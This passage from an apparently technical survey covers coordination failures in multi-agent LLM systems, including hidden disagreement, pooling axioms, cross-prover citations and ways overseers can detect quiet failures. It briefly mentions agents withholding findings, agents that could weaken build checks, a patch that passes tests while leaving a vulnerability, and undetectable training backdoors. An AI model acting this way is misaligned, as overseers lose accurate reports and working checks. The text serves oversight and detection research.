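- **γ**, the rate at which agents who see dissent switch from the wrong answer to the right one, minus the rate at which they switch the other way.

Suppose that only a few agents have the right answer. In each round, some of them give in and change their minds, which reduces their number by a fraction ca. The others speak up, which increases it by a fraction (1−c)γ. The number of agents with the right answer is therefore multiplied each round by

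1 − ca + (1−c)γ.

This is greater than 1, so that the minority grows, only if c is below the critical value

c* = γ/(γ + a).

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55. The minority grows by 5 percent per round when agents hide their disagreement half the time, but it shrinks by 6 percent per round when they hide it 60 percent of the time, and the group ends up with the wrong answer.

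Mansuri and colleagues measured these rates by asking each agent for both a private and a public answer. As the model predicts, teams gained less from discussion the further their rate of hidden disagreement was above the critical value. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but not clearly on a third, where agents answer questions from scattered documents. Telling agents that honest dissent is valuable reduced c, and telling them to value cohesion raised it.

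In a test of cause and effect, replacing agents' public answers with the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Replacing public answers with private ones helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones, so there was no hidden disagreement to reveal.

Adding a dissenter also has mixed effects. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to be adversarial, the group's accuracy rose from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, but the same change lowered accuracy for Gemini-2.5-Flash from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. An adversarial agent can break up a false consensus or disrupt a group that was sharing its facts well.

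Mansuri and colleagues' model tracks only agents' answers, and it underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority. In the logs, those recoveries happened when an agent shared evidence that only it had. A dissenter who says "I prefer North Hill" is easier to ignore than one who reports that a dam is about to release water.

### Asking the quietest agent

If agents do not volunteer their facts, something else can ask for them. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, add a controller that runs the discussion without contributing evidence or answering the question. Before each turn, every agent reports a probability for each option. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to estimate:

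- how uncertain the group is and how much its members disagree;
- whether the last message repeated old information or added new evidence;
- how long the discussion has become;
- whether the group is agreeing too early.

It flags premature consensus when the leading option has an average probability above 70 percent, the last message added little evidence, and the discussion is still in its first few rounds.

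The controller then has an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, reveal a new fact, or contribute after saying little. It assigns the first two tasks to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average, and the other two to the agent that has spoken least.

On HiddenBench, agents with a controller that followed fixed rules averaged 83 percent across 12 models, compared with 26 percent when they spoke in a fixed order without a controller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 43.1 to 100 percent. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, reached only 28.9 percent because it uses the facts poorly even when it has them all. On average, the fixed rules did slightly better than a small trained network or a language model as the controller.

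Babu and colleagues also calibrate the controller so that, with a chosen probability, its proposed action scores close to the best one available at that step. The score is their own measure of the state of the discussion, so the guarantee does not cover the final answer. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to try out every action before choosing one. The fixed rules averaged 82 percent on the same 12 models without this calibration.

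The controller's groups beat single agents with full information by 13 points on average. The single agents had to answer without discussion, so the comparison does not show that scattering the facts is useful. Discussion itself may help agents take in evidence gradually. A fairer test would let agents with full information discuss the task too.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline discussion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 38.4 percent without the controller in Babu and colleagues' tests, but 71.5 percent in the ordinary discussions that Ruan and colleagues ran on the same benchmark. With the controller, it scored 95.6 percent, still well above the 79.2 percent it scored when told to consider the other agents' minds, though the two setups differ in other ways.

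When Babu and colleagues removed one action at a time, accuracy fell most without the action that brings in quiet agents. Removing requests for new facts also lowered accuracy a great deal, while removing requests for agents to explain their disagreements made the least difference. The controller can find the quietest agent by counting messages, without tracking what that agent believes or what it thinks the others believe.

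### Larger groups

Larger groups of agents bring more facts to a discussion but also have more chances to leave one out. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 in groups of three to seven agents.

| Agents | Tasks | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

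Groups of five or more worked on newly generated tasks, so the fall can't be attributed to group size alone. With only five tasks per size, a few hard ones could also change the result, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

Scores would probably fall as groups grow even if each agent were equally likely to disclose its fact, because the generated tasks are meant to need every private fact. If each agent discloses its fact 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all the facts come out in 51 percent of discussions among three agents and 21 percent among seven. The measured score for seven agents is much lower than 21 percent. Agents in larger groups may disclose less, perhaps because a wrong majority forms before everyone has contributed, or the new tasks may be harder.

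Getting agents to disclose what they know is not always the main difficulty. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, which could send messages or share files. In the simplest problems, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

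DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, succeeded 62 percent of the time on the simplest problems and 12 percent on the hardest. With 50 or more agents, no model solved any of the hardest problems. On the simplest problems, the success rate stayed above 40 percent even with 100 agents.

Liu and colleagues conclude, contrary to what Li and colleagues found, that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. They cite DeepSeek's partial-credit score on the simplest problems, which was 88 percent, 26 points above its success rate. But partial credit measures how close an answer is to the correct one, not what the agent knew. An agent that never received one small part of a total could still get close to the right sum.

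The two results are compatible because the tasks are difficult for different reasons. Agents in Silo-Bench know that the data is split and that they need all of it, so they have an obvious reason to share, but they then have to carry out a long computation on what they receive. Agents in HiddenBench have a few facts that are easy to combine, but no sign that anything is missing. Requiring every agent to post everything solves the problem in HiddenBench but not the one in Silo-Bench, and it gives each agent more to read as the group grows.

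A group of agents can reach a correct answer without combining their information properly. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir divided the clues of a four-house logic puzzle among three agents. A language-model planner chose which agent to ask next. The agents could not talk to one another, but they shared a list of the remaining possibilities.

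A team of three language-model agents solved the puzzle, but 11 percent of the deductions that Osama and colleagues checked did not follow from the clues held by the agent that made them. The figure was 19 percent with a more formal style of prompt. A team of three logic programs that made only valid deductions got stuck.

The clues allow valid progress one step at a time. For example, once one agent rules David out of the first house, only Alice can live there, and another agent can then infer that the house is red. The planner kept asking about the same few things and did not find such sequences. This was a single puzzle, but judging by the final answers alone would have favored the team that broke the rules.

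## How can pooled proofs and axioms be checked?

In the logic puzzle, a program that checked each deduction could have rejected the ones that did not follow. But valid deductions are not enough when agents also pool axioms, the statements they accept without proof. Two sets of axioms can each be consistent but contradict each other when combined, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

Suppose Anne and Bill answer questions about a shop's refunds.

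| Agent | Axiom | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | Every refund has approval | ∀x (Refund(x) → Approved(x)) |
| Bill | The shop pays refunds under $50 without approval | ∀x (Refund(x) ∧ Under50(x) → Paid(x) ∧ ¬Approved(x)) |
| Bill | There is a $30 refund, r | Refund(r) ∧ Under50(r) |

Either agent's axioms could be true of some shop, but no shop satisfies all three. By Anne's axiom the $30 refund has approval, and by Bill's it does not. An agent that accepts both can prove anything, for instance that the warehouse is on fire:

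1. The refund has approval, so either the refund has approval or the warehouse is on fire.
2. The refund does not have approval, so the warehouse is on fire.

Both steps are valid. Mathematicians and engineers write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants. A small trusted part of each program, the proof kernel, checks every step. A kernel would accept this proof because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the axioms.

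The contradiction may also appear after the axioms are pooled. Without the $30 refund, the pooled axioms are consistent, but they imply that there are no refunds under $50, which neither agent believed before. The agents see no sign of a problem until the first such refund is added. They therefore have to check for contradictions whenever they add facts, as well as when they first pool their axioms.

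### Finding the clash

Anne and Bill do not have to show each other all their axioms to find out that they disagree. A theorem by Abraham Robinson, which ten Cate and Comer (2025) present in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, applies to axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". The union of two sets of axioms, Σ₁ and Σ₂, is contradictory if and only if there is a sentence φ, in vocabulary that both sets use, such that

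Σ₁ implies φ and Σ₂ implies ¬φ.

Anne's and Bill's axioms both use the terms "refund" and "approved", but only Bill's mention payment and the $50 limit. Bill's axioms imply that some refund is not approved, while Anne's imply that every refund is approved. Anne and Bill can find the contradiction by comparing what their axioms imply about refunds and approval, without discussing payment or the limit.

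Robinson's joint consistency theorem follows from the interpolation theorem that William Craig published in 1957. If a statement α implies a statement β, there is a statement θ, called an interpolant, such that α implies θ, θ implies β, and θ uses only vocabulary that α and β share. In an example from ten Cate and Comer, α is "there is a cat, and every cat is big and green", and β is "there is something big that is a cat or a dog". One interpolant is "some cat is big".

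Suppose the union of two sets of axioms is contradictory. A proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many axioms. Let α be the conjunction of the ones from the first set and β the conjunction of the ones from the second. They cannot both be true, so α implies ¬β, and there is an interpolant θ between α and ¬β. The first set implies θ. Since θ implies ¬β, the second set implies ¬θ. The two sets therefore contradict each other on a sentence in their shared vocabulary, which is the result known as Robinson's theorem.

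The theorem guarantees that such a sentence exists, but agents may not find it, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a set of first-order axioms is consistent. The guarantee also fails if the agents assume there are only finitely many things. Suppose Anne's axioms divide a company's staff into pairs, while Bill's divide them into pairs plus one group of three. If the company is finite, Anne's axioms require an even number of people and Bill's an odd number, so the two sets conflict. But Anne and Bill use different words for their groupings, and ten Cate and Comer note that no first-order sentence in Anne and Bill's shared vocabulary can express "the number is even".

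Agents must also use the same words with the same meanings. If Bill had written "authorized" where Anne wrote "approved", the union of their axioms would be consistent and their disagreement would stay hidden. If both wrote "approved", but Anne meant an automatic check and Bill meant a manager's signature, they would find a contradiction even though they didn't disagree.

### Reasoning without reading every axiom

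Interpolation also lets agents draw conclusions together without reading one another's axioms. In *Improving the Efficiency of Reasoning Through Structure-Based Reformulation*, Amir and McIlraith divide a set of axioms into partitions, using an espresso machine as their example. Two partitions exchange only sentences in the vocabulary they share, which Amir and McIlraith call their communication language.

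| Partition | Axioms | Known facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Either the pump is on or someone fills the machine by hand. Filling by hand supplies water, and so does a working pump that is on. | The pump works | There is water |
| Boiler | There is steam exactly when there is water and a working boiler is on | The boiler works and is on | There is steam |
| Drinks | There is coffee or tea, and steam with either makes a hot drink | None | There is a hot drink |

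The water partition's axioms do not determine whether the pump is on, but they imply that there is water either way. The partition passes only that conclusion to the boiler partition, which can then reason without any reference to the pump. The boiler partition then passes on only the conclusion that there is steam.

If the links between partitions form a tree, this procedure can prove everything about the drinks that follows from the pooled axioms. If the links form a loop, the agents first have to remove one link and add its vocabulary to the other links in the loop, so some partitions share more vocabulary. Inoue, Bourgne and Okamoto (2011), in *Complete Distributed Consequence Finding with Message Passing*, generalize the method from answering a particular question to deriving every consequence of the pooled axioms.

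The method saves the most work when partitions share few symbols. Suppose two partitions each have 20 yes-or-no symbols of their own and share three more. Testing every combination of values for the pooled axioms could take 2⁴³ tests, or about 9 trillion. If the agents instead search each partition separately for each of the eight combinations of shared values, they need at most 8 × 2 × 2²⁰ tests, or about 17 million. Each additional shared symbol doubles this number. The length of the sentences that partitions exchange can also grow exponentially with the number of shared symbols.

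The agents can look for contradictions by running the procedure with "false" as the statement to prove. Bill would then send Anne the sentence "some refund does not have approval", and she would derive a contradiction from it. They would then know what they disagree about, but not which of them is wrong.

### Citing a proof from another system

Consistent axioms may still be false. When a claim is about mathematics or a precisely specified system, agents can demand a proof. Each proof assistant has its own language and kernel, and a proof that is hard to write in one may be easy in another. In *Federated Formal Verification*, Falda (2026) combines several proof assistants to verify parts of Mercury, a high-frequency trading platform at the company Bullish.

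One of those parts is Mercury's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across several servers even when some of them crash. Engineers describe the protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and each statement they have to prove about it is an obligation. Falda's method lets them meet an obligation with a proof from elsewhere:

1. In place of a proof, the TLA+ file cites a theorem in another system, such as the proof assistants Coq and Lean.
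2. Every time the engineers build the software, the build process runs the other system's kernel on the cited proof.
3. The build process also lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, using a command built into Coq or Lean. The build fails if the list includes anything beyond a few standard axioms, or if the proof has an unfinished step.
4. For important obligations, the build fails unless independent verifiers agree. Coq and Lean have both verified theorems for all 18 Raft statements that rely on citations. The build requires both verdicts for 14 of them. For three, it also requires a pass from Apalache, a model checker that searches for counterexamples among all runs of the protocol up to a fixed length.

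Listing the axioms also guards against the refund problem. If an agent added "every refund has approval" as an axiom, the build would list it and fail. The agent could only make it an explicit premise of the theorem, and someone would then have to prove the premise.

An AI coordinator picks a suitable proof system for each obligation, and a team of 20 specialist agents attempts the proofs. A specialist that gets stuck must report the failure, and the coordinator then tries a different system. One obligation would have taken an estimated 8 to 15 hours to prove directly in TLA+, but took less than two hours after the coordinator redirected it to Coq.

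The kernel gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, and no agent has the authority to declare a theorem proved, so the coordinator does not have to work out what a specialist believes or whether it is honest. This works only if the agents cannot weaken the checks. Falda reports that running more than six or seven specialists at once slowed them down, partly because they competed for access to the build script. The citation checks are part of the same build process, so someone has to review any changes agents make to it.

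### Twenty-six axioms in seventeen hours

Before Falda's main test, on April 26, 2026, the Raft proofs relied on 26 unproved axioms. After 17 active hours they relied on none of them. The number stayed at 26 for nine hours while the agents prepared. It then fell by ten in one hour and by eleven in the next, and reached zero in the fourteenth hour.

Falda compares this with three baselines.

| Baseline | Cost | Claimed speed-up |
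|---|---|---|
| One specialist proving the same 26 axioms in turn | 5–7 person-months, by the team's own estimate | 50–60 times |
| The team's earlier proof method | 30–40 hours per axiom, estimated from similar Raft proofs | About 60 times |
| IronFleet, a Microsoft project that verified a related protocol | 3.7 person-years, as published | 453 or 635 times, depending on the length of a working year |

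None of these is a controlled comparison. Nobody carried out the single-specialist version, so the time it would take is a guess by the people who built the faster method. The comparison with the earlier method uses figures of about 30 minutes to write each Coq proof and 34 seconds to check it. IronFleet covered a different protocol and also proved that the running program matched its specification, which Falda's method does not do. The comparisons with IronFleet and the single specialist also set 17 hours of elapsed time, during which several agents worked at once, against hours of human labor. Falda's method probably saved a lot of elapsed time, but these baselines cannot show how much.

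Falda also reports four bugs in Mercury's production code. Three were in libraries that process web data. CBMC, a tool that searches C programs for errors, found these three after several standard testing tools had missed them. The fourth involved perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date whose holders make regular funding payments. The program did not convert the funding rate to the scale used for individual accounts. Under certain conditions, this would have multiplied customers' charges by 10¹², turning one cent into $10 billion.

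None of the four bugs was found by citing one system's theorem in another. CBMC examined the code directly, and the funding error triggered an assertion in a unit test that a tool had generated from the TLA+ specification. These finds are good evidence for checking programs against specifications, but they provide little evidence about the value of exchanging theorems.

### Is it the same theorem?

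A kernel can confirm that a cited theorem has a valid proof, but not that the theorem means the same as the obligation. In Falda's system, people assert that the two mean the same, without a kernel proving it. Suppose the obligation is "every refund has approval" and the cited theorem is "every refund of $50 or more has approval". Coq and Lean might both accept the proof and list no suspicious axioms. The build would then pass even if the shop had paid a $30 refund without approval. This quiet failure would produce no error or disagreement.

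The Raft proofs had a mismatch of this kind. One obligation covered the logs of every pair of servers, but the cited Coq theorem covered only pairs of logs with a common ancestor. Apalache found a six-step violation of the original claim, and the team then added the common ancestor to the obligation as a premise. This weakened the claim, as removing an axiom can, so anyone who needs the original claim has to prove separately that the premise holds.

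Apalache exposed the mismatch by testing the original statement. A second proof of the narrower theorem, in Lean for example, would not have exposed it. Falda also considers agreement between Coq and Lean weaker evidence than agreement between a proof assistant and a model checker, because Coq and Lean use closely related logics. AI agents may also misread an obligation in the same way when they translate it into both languages. Both kernels would then accept the wrong theorem, so their agreement should not count as two independent confirmations.

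Robinson's theorem doesn't help here because it locates disagreements in a shared vocabulary. A TLA+ specification and a Coq theorem share no vocabulary until someone translates between them.

Falda suggests three ways to let a kernel check the match. Engineers could define the meaning of TLA+ inside the other system, as the Bythos project has done in Coq. This takes a lot of work up front but covers every obligation. They could instead prove a set of translation rules correct and reuse them. Or they could write a separate proof of equivalence for each citation, which takes less work but helps with only one obligation. Even with such a proof, people would have to judge whether the obligation captures what they want the system to do.

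### Recording who vouches for what

Another approach is to make someone sign for the translation. Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller, in *About Trust and Proof*, describe the Distributed Assertion Management Framework, which lets proof systems use one another's theorems without rechecking the proofs. Its basic record has the form

K says (Γ ⊢ N),

which means that agent K vouches that statement N follows from the statements in the list Γ. An agent may be a person or a program. It signs the record with a cryptographic key, so nobody else can alter the record without invalidating the signature. The record can also name the tool that produced the result. If it names none, the agent takes full responsibility.

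Each user keeps a list of trusted agents. Two rules then determine what the user can rely on:

- If K vouches that M follows from Γ₁, and that N follows from M together with Γ₂, then K also vouches that N follows from Γ₁ and Γ₂.
- If K₂ trusts K₁, then K₂ also vouches for whatever K₁ has published.

Al Wardani and colleagues demonstrate this with the theorem that the nth Fibonacci number equals n² only when n is 0, 1 or 12. λProlog, a logic programming language, computes the numbers up to the twelfth, which is 144. Coq proves that the nth Fibonacci number is greater than n² whenever n is greater than 12. A third system, Abella, lacks Coq's tools for arithmetic, so it imports both results and completes the proof.

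Coq defines the Fibonacci numbers with a function and Abella with a relation, so the Coq theorem needs a translation. The framework stores this translation, called an adapter, as a separate signed claim that the Abella statement follows from the Coq statement. Al Wardani and colleagues wrote the adapters for this example by hand, so the records list an agent but no tool.

Neither framework proves that a translation is right. Falda's build rechecks the proofs but relies on someone's claim that the translation is correct. The assertion framework rechecks nothing, but if a translation turns out to be wrong, users can see who signed it and which results depend on it. Rechecking is sometimes impractical, since one published proof that Al Wardani and colleagues mention takes up two petabytes. Where it is feasible, engineers could combine the two methods by signing each citation as an adapter and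 running the kernel on every build.

The framework also avoids the out-of-date copies that cause problems in shared logs. It derives each record's address from the record's content, so a citation always leads to the exact text its author meant.

A record can state that Anne vouches for a theorem, but not that Anne says Bill vouches for it. Al Wardani and colleagues deliberately leave out such nested claims. Users need to know whom to trust, but they don't have to model what the trusted agents think of one another. They still have to watch for contradictions, because neither rule ensures that trusted agents agree. A user who imported both Anne's and Bill's contradictory refund axioms could again prove that the warehouse is on fire.

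### True, or produced as declared?

Much of what agents pool, such as test results and trained models, has no formal proof. Other agents may still be able to check that the contributor produced it as declared. Researchers have studied this in federated learning, where several organizations train a model together without sharing their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends the updated model to an aggregator. The aggregator combines the updates, often by averaging them, and sends the result back for another round.

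*SoK*, by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, surveys 13 systems that provide evidence about this process. Some use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Others use protected hardware that certifies which program it ran. The survey distinguishes seven claims that such evidence can support.

| Claim | Systems that address it (of 13) |
|---|---|
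| The hospital used the dataset it registered | 2 |
| The hospital followed the declared training procedure | 6 |
| The hospital's update is within declared limits | 5 |
| The update belongs to this round and is not a copy of an old one | 1 |
| The aggregator admitted exactly the updates that passed the checks | 2 |
| The aggregator combined them by the declared rule | 10 |
| The aggregator gave everyone the same result | 3 |

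Evidence for one claim may not establish the others. A hospital can choose numbers within the limits without training anything, or follow the training procedure on data it never registered. Even if every hospital is honest, the aggregator can combine their updates incorrectly.

Proving that a hospital trained a model correctly takes a lot of computation, which grows with the product of the model's size, the amount of data and the number of passes over it. According to Rizzini and colleagues, systems that prove the full training do so only for very small models, and several others check a substitute, such as the accuracy of the result. Showing that everyone received the same result takes little computation, however large the model is, but only three systems do it. Without this check, two hospitals could receive different models and each assume that they had the same one, like agents that read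 different copies of a shared log.

None of the seven claims is about the model's quality. A hospital that has mislabeled its scans can prove that it followed the declared procedure on exactly the data it registered, and its update will still make the model worse. Testing the model could reveal the damage, but tests cannot replace evidence about the process. Rizzini and colleagues cite a proof that a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden flaw, called a backdoor, that no efficient test can detect and that the trainer can exploit later.

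The agents investigating the outage would need both kinds of check. Agent B could prove that it ran the declared test on the login module and reported the result accurately. If B had tested an out-of-date log, this evidence would be genuine, but its finding could still be false. The agents could catch this mistake by tying the evidence to the current version of the log, as some federated systems tie an update to the current round. This would not catch a test too weak to detect the fault, and no check on what B posted could reveal a finding B had withheld.

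## How can hidden coordination failures be detected?

An overseer with access to Agent B's files could discover a finding that B had withheld, but would need a reason to look, and the group's answer may not provide one.

Whether a failure counts as hidden depends on the checks a system already runs. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, define a silent failure in code repair as a patch that passes the usual checks (the code parses and passes its tests) but fails a stricter one. The stricter checks look for security flaws and estimate how easily an attacker could exploit them. In one example, an agent has to repair a program that builds shell commands from outside input. The agent adds a length check and renames some variables but leaves the dangerous call in place. The patch passes because the tests use only harmless input.

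The same approach works for a team of agents. A run is a quiet failure if its outcome is wrong but it produced none of the routine warning signs, such as error messages, timeouts, failed tests, objections from other agents or requests for human help. To establish that the outcome is wrong, an overseer needs a reference the team lacked, such as the true state of a database or the answer the team would have reached with all the facts.

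| Failure | What an observer sees | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent withholds a fact | The agents agree, and everything they posted is true | Rerun the decision with all facts disclosed, or plant a private fact and see whether it surfaces |
| The shared record contains a false entry | The agents reason correctly from the same record | Plant a false entry in a test copy and time how long it takes someone to trace it |
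| An agent uses a stale entry | The agent's action fits the copy it read | Compare the version it read with the version current when it acted |
| Agents use one word with two meanings | The agents seem to agree | Ask each agent separately what follows in a specific case |
| An agent passes off a shallow belief as a deep one | The answer is plausible, and the record supports it | Ask a question that has a different answer at each depth |
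| An agent misjudges its partner's order | The agents keep colliding or waiting, though each one's reasoning looks sensible | Log each agent's predictions of its partner and score them |

### Rerunning a decision with all the facts

An overseer can test whether missing facts affected a decision by saving each agent's files and instructions at the time of the decision, then rerunning the same agents with everything that any of them had and comparing the answers. Suppose the agents investigating the outage originally blamed the login module. If they blame the search module once they all have B's finding, the original discussion failed to use something the group knew.

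A further run can help show what went wrong. In it, the agents get only a clean list of the facts posted in the original discussion.

| Answer from posted facts | Answer from all facts | Likely cause of the original mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | An agent withheld a fact |
| Right | Right | The agents overlooked facts that someone had posted |
| Wrong | Wrong | An entry is false, a fact is missing altogether, or the agents cannot draw the conclusion |

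HiddenBench makes a similar comparison on tasks with known answers. An overseer of a deployed system may not know the right answer, but still has reason to investigate if the system changes its answer after full disclosure.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each version needs many runs. If a team is right in 12 of 20 ordinary runs and 16 of 20 runs with full disclosure, the difference could easily be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the same success rates hold over 100 runs of each version (60 and 80 right).

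In a disclosure rerun, the overseer should also keep the agents' organization fixed and change only the information they receive. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that many comparisons between ways of organizing agents also change what the agents can find out, so a better result may come from the extra information. To avoid this, they kept the model, tools, prompt template and output limit the same across the five ways they compared. Full disclosure also makes the prompt longer, which can affect the answer. Adding irrelevant text to the ordinary runs, equal in length to the disclosed information, would control for this.

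### Planting facts and errors

A disclosure rerun examines a decision that the agents have already made. To measure how well a team shares information in general, an overseer can give one agent a private fact that ought to change the group's answer, and then record whether:

1. the agent posts the fact;
2. another agent uses it;
3. the group's answer changes.

The planted fact has to matter to the task. Repeating a random code word shows that an agent can pass on text, but not that it can recognize what the others need. The overseer should also vary which agent gets the fact and whether it supports the group's currently preferred option, because some agents share mainly what supports their own choice. If the fact comes up in 18 of 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 percent.

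Testers can plant errors to check whether a team of agents can correct its shared record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a factory where one agent forecasts demand and others order materials, plan production and book transport. They suggest putting a single wrong figure into a sandboxed copy of the system, then measuring how much money the agents waste because of it and how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to that figure.

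Stale entries are easier to detect if every entry has a version number and the system logs which version each agent read. A tester can change an entry just after an agent reads it, then see whether the agent checks again before acting.

### When agents mean different things

Reid and colleagues also give an example in which an agent managing a power grid reports that the grid is "stable". A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean that the outage is fully resolved. Searching the messages for contradictions would find none, since both agents use the same word.

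Reid and colleagues suggest asking an agent to explain what it currently knows about the task, which may reveal a mismatch. Agents will find it harder to answer with the same ambiguous word if the question is about a specific action. A tester could ask both agents whether customers can safely turn all their appliances back on. If the grid agent says no and the announcement agent says yes, they mean different things by "stable". Specific cases could also help test unproved correspondences between theorems, since a case may satisfy the cited theorem but violate the original obligation.

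### Scoring predictions about partners

Reid and colleagues propose testing how well an agent models its partner by having the agent place "bets" on what the partner will do next. A separate program compares the bets with the partner's actual behavior.

A lenient scoring rule can credit an agent with predicting an action that its partner has already begun. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) studied a robot and a simulated human doing household tasks together without exchanging messages. Suppose the human is walking to a table to put down a cup. Under the lenient rule, "walk to the table" is a correct prediction because it matches the current action. Under the strict rule, only "put down the cup" is correct. Switching to the strict rule cut accuracy at predicting the type of action by more than a third on average.

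Asking an agent to predict its partner's action can also change the behavior the test is meant to measure. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks with each of four language models, under four conditions that differed in what the agents could see or share. When agents had to predict their partner's action before choosing their own, their success rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and condition, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. They also mentioned their partner much more often in their reasoning, so frequent mentions are poor evidence of useful modeling. The prediction prompt also described the partner's possible actions, which may have contributed to the fall. A safer test would ask a copy of the agent for the prediction, without showing the answer to the agent that acts.

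The score also needs a baseline. If a partner waits 70 percent of the time, an agent that always predicts "wait" is right 70 percent of the time without modeling anything.

A prediction score far below chance suggests that the agent has misjudged its partner's order. In Mu and colleagues' game, where agents have to choose different options, two order-1 agents that get stuck on the same option mispredict each other's choices in every round, whereas random guesses would be right about half the time.

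An agent can predict its teammate well and still act badly, so *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) reports two measures for agents in a cooking game. The first is how accurately an agent predicts its teammate's skill. The second, the "belief-action gap rate", is how often the agent still chooses an action that is out of date, duplicates its teammate's work or fails to complement it.

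### Asking questions that reveal depth

To find out how many layers of belief an agent is tracking, a tester can ask a question that has a different answer at each depth, as HopToM does. In a working system, the message log can supply the material. Suppose a team hears about new software releases only through these announcements:

| Release | Who heard the announcement, together |
|---|---|
| 4 | Anne, Bill and Cath |
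| 5 | Anne, Bill and Cath |
| 6 | Anne and Bill |
| 7 | Anne |

The tester asks Anne which release Bill thinks Cath believes is current. The right answer is 5. If Anne says 6, she has given Bill's own belief, and if she says 7, she has given her own. Release 4 is included to catch an agent that simply names the oldest release. Anne has a one in four chance of guessing correctly, so the tester needs several such questions.

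### Keeping the record outside the model

Ordinary software could prevent some of these failures if it, rather than a language model, kept track of who knows what. HopTrace uses a program to search its records, but a language model still writes them. *Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) checks each update before it enters the shared record. The update must fit an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things the record can describe and how they relate. If the ontology contains "approved" but not "authorized", an agent cannot accidentally add "authorized" as a second term.

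When an update passes the check, the software notifies the agents whose part of the record it affects, and they fetch the change. Their copies can be out of date until then. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission with 250 agents and more than 11,000 updates, the copies converged even though agents did not always receive updates promptly. The check tests an update's form, so a false update can still pass. An update that uses "approved" in the wrong sense can also pass.

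### A guard that checks knowledge before an action

Under the knowledge of preconditions principle, an agent that must act only when φ is true must know φ when it acts. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi et al., 2026) proposes enforcing such conditions with a program called a guard. The language model can propose an action, which the guard then allows or blocks.

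In the mathematical model of gossip, each agent starts with one secret, and two agents who call each other exchange all the secrets they have. Under one possible rule, Anne may call Bill only if she does not yet know his secret.

1. The language model proposes a call between Anne and Bill.
2. The guard looks up Anne's secrets in an exact record. Bill's is not among them, so it permits the call.
3. The software adds each caller's secrets to the other's list.
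4. If the model proposes the same call again, the guard refuses and reports which condition failed.

A condition can also concern what an agent knows about someone else. Suppose Anne may act only if she knows that Bill has Cath's secret. The guard permits the action only if Bill has the secret in every sequence of calls that would have looked the same to Anne. If Bill and Cath have spoken without Anne's knowledge, Bill has the secret but Anne does not know that he does, so she may not act. If Anne then calls Bill, she receives Cath's secret from him, so she knows he has it and may act.

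The guard permits a call only if its condition is true according to the record, however confident the language model is. Even if Anne considers it 99 percent likely that Bill has the secret, she does not know it as long as another possibility remains. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities, without reducing any to zero, never changes the guard's decision.

A proof shows that, in the standard version of gossip, an algorithm can always check conditions with at most one layer of knowledge. The proof does not cover nested conditions such as "Bill knows that Anne knows about the deposit", which agents need when they must act in a fixed order.

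The language model still has to propose useful calls. Three agents need at least three calls to share all their secrets. If the model always has at least a one-in-four chance of proposing a call that brings them closer to that goal, and no other call sets them back, they need at most 12 proposals on average.

The guard's guarantee depends on the record matching what the agents know. In the mathematical model, a call always transfers every secret. A language model that writes its own messages might leave one out, and the record would then wrongly show that the listener had received it. Nasiri and colleagues do not model free-form messages and have not yet published an implementation or experiments.

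### Programs that cannot deadlock

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes how to use software to control the order of messages. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. A developer describes the whole workflow in a language based on these charts, and a system called ZipperGen turns that description into a separate program for each agent.

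In one example, a planner decides whether its plan needs a review. If it does, the planner sends the plan to a reviewer, who sends comments to an orchestrator. Either way, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the orchestrator. The result may arrive before any comments do, and the orchestrator can't tell from it whether comments are coming. ZipperGen therefore makes the planner tell the orchestrator which choice it made, so the orchestrator knows whether to wait without having to model the planner's reasoning.

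Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs can never deadlock, because any partial run can continue to completion. The proof, which has been checked in the Lean proof assistant, assumes that every loop eventually ends and that every call to a language model returns. The agents still decide what their messages say, so the reviewer can approve a bad plan or leave out an important objection.

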